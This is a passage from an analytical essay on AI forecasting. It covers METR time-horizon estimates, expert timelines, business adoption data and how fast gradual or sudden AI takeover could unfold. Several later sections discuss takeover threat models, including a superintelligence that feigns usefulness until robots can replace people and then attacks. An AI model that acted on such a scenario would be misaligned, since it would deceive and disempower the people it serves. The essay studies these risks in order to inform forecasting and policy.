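Both inputs could be wrong. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions, but that errors in estimating how long tasks take people could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found a larger discrepancy between METR's data and the work that employees give to AI inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the horizon extrapolated from METR's data is 33 times the one measured at OpenAI and 41 times the one measured at Google. The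 table uses the factor of 33 for illustration, although METR's 27-hour horizon is based on a lower success rate.

| Assumption | Months until a 167-hour horizon | Months until a 2,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours now, doubling every 3.6 months | 9 | 22 |
| Horizon 2.3 times shorter | 14 | 27 |
| Horizon 33 times shorter | 28 | 41 |
| 27 hours now, doubling every 7.2 months | 19 | 45 |

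Even if the horizon is 33 times shorter, it reaches a working year only about a year and a half later, because five doublings make up the difference. Slower growth matters more, since the delay it causes keeps getting longer. Naam's more important finding is therefore that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolated. If that continues, the estimate of 22 months is far too short.

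In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that the tenfold increase in task length from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI systems than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose by a fairly steady amount each time task length was multiplied by the same factor. That makes extrapolating to longer tasks less arbitrary, but a 2,000-hour task is still far longer than those in the data.

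A model with a 2,000-hour horizon would not necessarily be able to run a town. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work and that agents do worse on messier ones. Its November tests included jobs that require judgement, such as designing a new evaluation for AI models. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the newest models had reached "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. Most of a council's work also requires judgement. It may take years to learn whether a budget was good, and residents may still disagree.

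### Forecasts from 2027 to 2040

METR's findings about Anthropic changed several forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows AI down. The term means, roughly, AI that a company would rather have with no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers with no AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

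They calculate that AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4%. Such a large surprise is a good reason to revise a forecast. But METR's report influenced the revision most, so much of the new forecast rests on evidence that few people have seen, about one company. The forecasters had also concluded in August that time horizons were a poor guide to when AI could take over all coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon that would take, or whether any finite one would be enough.

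Paul Christiano, who wrote the whimper scenario, has since changed emphasis. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano now sees a 1 in 3 chance that, if nothing slows AI down, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. A society on that path would have little time to lose control gradually. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who earlier in 2026 would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) gives the main reason, which is that automating AI research could compress a great deal of progress into one year.

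Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo, the first author of *AI 2027*, puts it at more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil still expects AI to improve before then, and predicts that during 2027 it will learn to beat any game on the online store Steam and to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. The two disagree mostly about whether the software loop can run far without more computing power. Evidence that progress has doubled at one company favours Kokotajlo, but it covers only the beginning of the loop, when both would expect some acceleration.

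Erdil's median date would give society about fourteen more years to adapt to AI, almost as long as the town had, while the AI Futures Project's forecast might leave it one or two.

### How quickly people put AI to use

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI. The share that had used it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025, according to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*. The Bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function. On the new question, the share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026, according to Census figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Large firms use AI more than smaller ones. A chart by Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, puts the share at 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees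 and 23.8% for those with 20 to 49.

The share of firms using AI grew by about two-fifths in just under eleven months. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows nearly eightfold in the same period. If adoption kept rising by a little over eight percentage points a year, about 35% of firms would use AI at the start of 2028, and half would by late 2029. On the AI Futures Project's forecast, AI might therefore be better than the top experts at nearly everything while most American firms were still not using it.

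Using AI also doesn't mean handing decisions to it. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. 69% of firms used AI, a much higher share than in the Census data, but the executives themselves used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years. In the Census survey, 95.7% of firms said it had not affected their number of employees in the previous six months.

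Regular counts like these are harder to find for government use of AI. The earlier congressional and federal examples show that officials have begun to use it, but not how fast that use is spreading.

### Why use might lag behind ability

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* predicted this kind of gap. It separates inventing a technology from building useful products, and both of these from the slower process of people and organisations learning to use them. Electricity is the usual example. Factories gained little from it for decades, until their owners replaced a single central engine with many small motors and rearranged the buildings to suit. There is a limit to how fast people and institutions can change, and regulation slows them further where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals.

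In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote lecture to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) accepted that AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI improving itself. Even then, Narayanan argued, no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, because people would still have to fit the technology into their jobs.

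The 2026 data support this account of ordinary firms. AI improved enormously, while most businesses barely changed how they worked. The data are weaker evidence that adoption will stay slow, because these businesses were responding to the AI of 2025 and 2026. AI that could do all office work could also do much of what a firm needs to do to adopt it, such as rewriting old software, moving records and training staff. It couldn't pass a law or win over a suspicious workforce by itself, so some of the delay would remain.

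The AI companies themselves have adopted AI quickly. OpenAI's researchers use coding agents all day, often several at once, and Udinmwen reports that some run up computing bills of $23,000 a day. An intelligence explosion requires only a few companies to adopt AI quickly for one kind of work, so slow adoption by hospitals and councils would not prevent it.

Slow adoption weakens the case for a gradual takeover more than the case for a sudden one. If AI both improves and spreads slowly, people have decades to delegate and adapt, but also to notice that they are losing control. But if it improves quickly while spreading slowly, a system could become powerful enough to seize control while people still ran nearly everything. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is reassuring about jobs, but less so about a sudden takeover, because a system that took power by force would not need institutions to adopt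 it first.

### Gradual without being slow

Defenders of gradual scenarios can answer that a takeover is "gradual" if it involves no decisive act, however quickly it happens. Many attractive steps could take place over three years instead of thirty. For example, a firm could voluntarily replace its managers with AI in a single quarter.

Rapid progress could also make people dependent on AI without anyone losing a skill. In the bridge example, the remaining inspectors could cover less than half the work after seven years of retirements. Suppose instead that AI makes inspection so cheap that the amount of work doubles every year. The original 1,000 inspectors, all still employed and with their skills intact, could do half of it after one year and an eighth after three. The town's hourly reports had the same effect. This kind of dependence is easier to reverse as long as the inspectors are still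 there, because in an emergency people could go back to inspecting each bridge once a year.

Competition could speed up each step as well. If better AI arrived every few months and each version gave its users a large advantage, a firm that spent two years testing a system would fall several versions behind. Executives use AI for only 1.5 hours a week, so this pressure has been weak so far, probably because most firms haven't gained much from AI yet. The pressure would grow if they gained more.

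Early dependence on AI could make a later sudden takeover by AI easier, just as it could help people plotting a coup. If a takeover came in 2027 or 2028, when only about a third of American firms used AI, dependence in the wider economy would probably have contributed little. Dependence in a few critical places, such as AI laboratories and armed forces, could matter even then. The argument is stronger for a takeover in the 2030s.

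A gradual phase might also come after superintelligence. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the system can outwit people but still needs them to run the mines and factories, so it spends about two years making itself useful while they build the robots that will replace them, and only then attacks. A superintelligence that never found it worthwhile to attack could gain control in the same way. This possibility depends on how long it takes to build robots and power stations, and better software can shorten that time but not eliminate it.

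### What could happen in three years and what would take thirty

The economic versions of gradual takeover could still happen if AI progressed rapidly. In the earlier example, AI-directed activity grew by 30% a year and overtook human spending in the thirteenth year. If it doubled every year, it would overtake human spending in the fifth. Korinek and Suh's five-year simulation and Critch's flash economy already involve fast change.

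A state could stop needing its citizens' taxes almost as quickly. Its need for soldiers, police and nurses would last longer, because replacing them requires building and maintaining machines. Laws could also change at different speeds. A council can rewrite its by-laws in a year, but constitutions and treaties usually take much longer to change, unless people rush in a crisis.

Fast progress would remove much of the time that critics count on for resistance. A reform that takes six years to organise would come too late if the process took three. Fast progress would also be easier to notice. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause or slower development, which few voters would have considered when AI was only a better tool for tasks like answering letters. If governments agreed to slow AI down, a sudden takeover would be less likely and people would have more time to prepare, but there would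 also be more time for the slower kinds of adaptation to happen.

Changes in skills and wants are the slowest of these. A profession that stops training newcomers still has experienced members ten years later. A society's idea of a good life changes largely as new generations grow up with different expectations. Faster AI progress can't speed up these changes. There can't be a contented citizen like Ana, who has never wanted a say in her country's laws, until about twenty years after AI begins to run the country.
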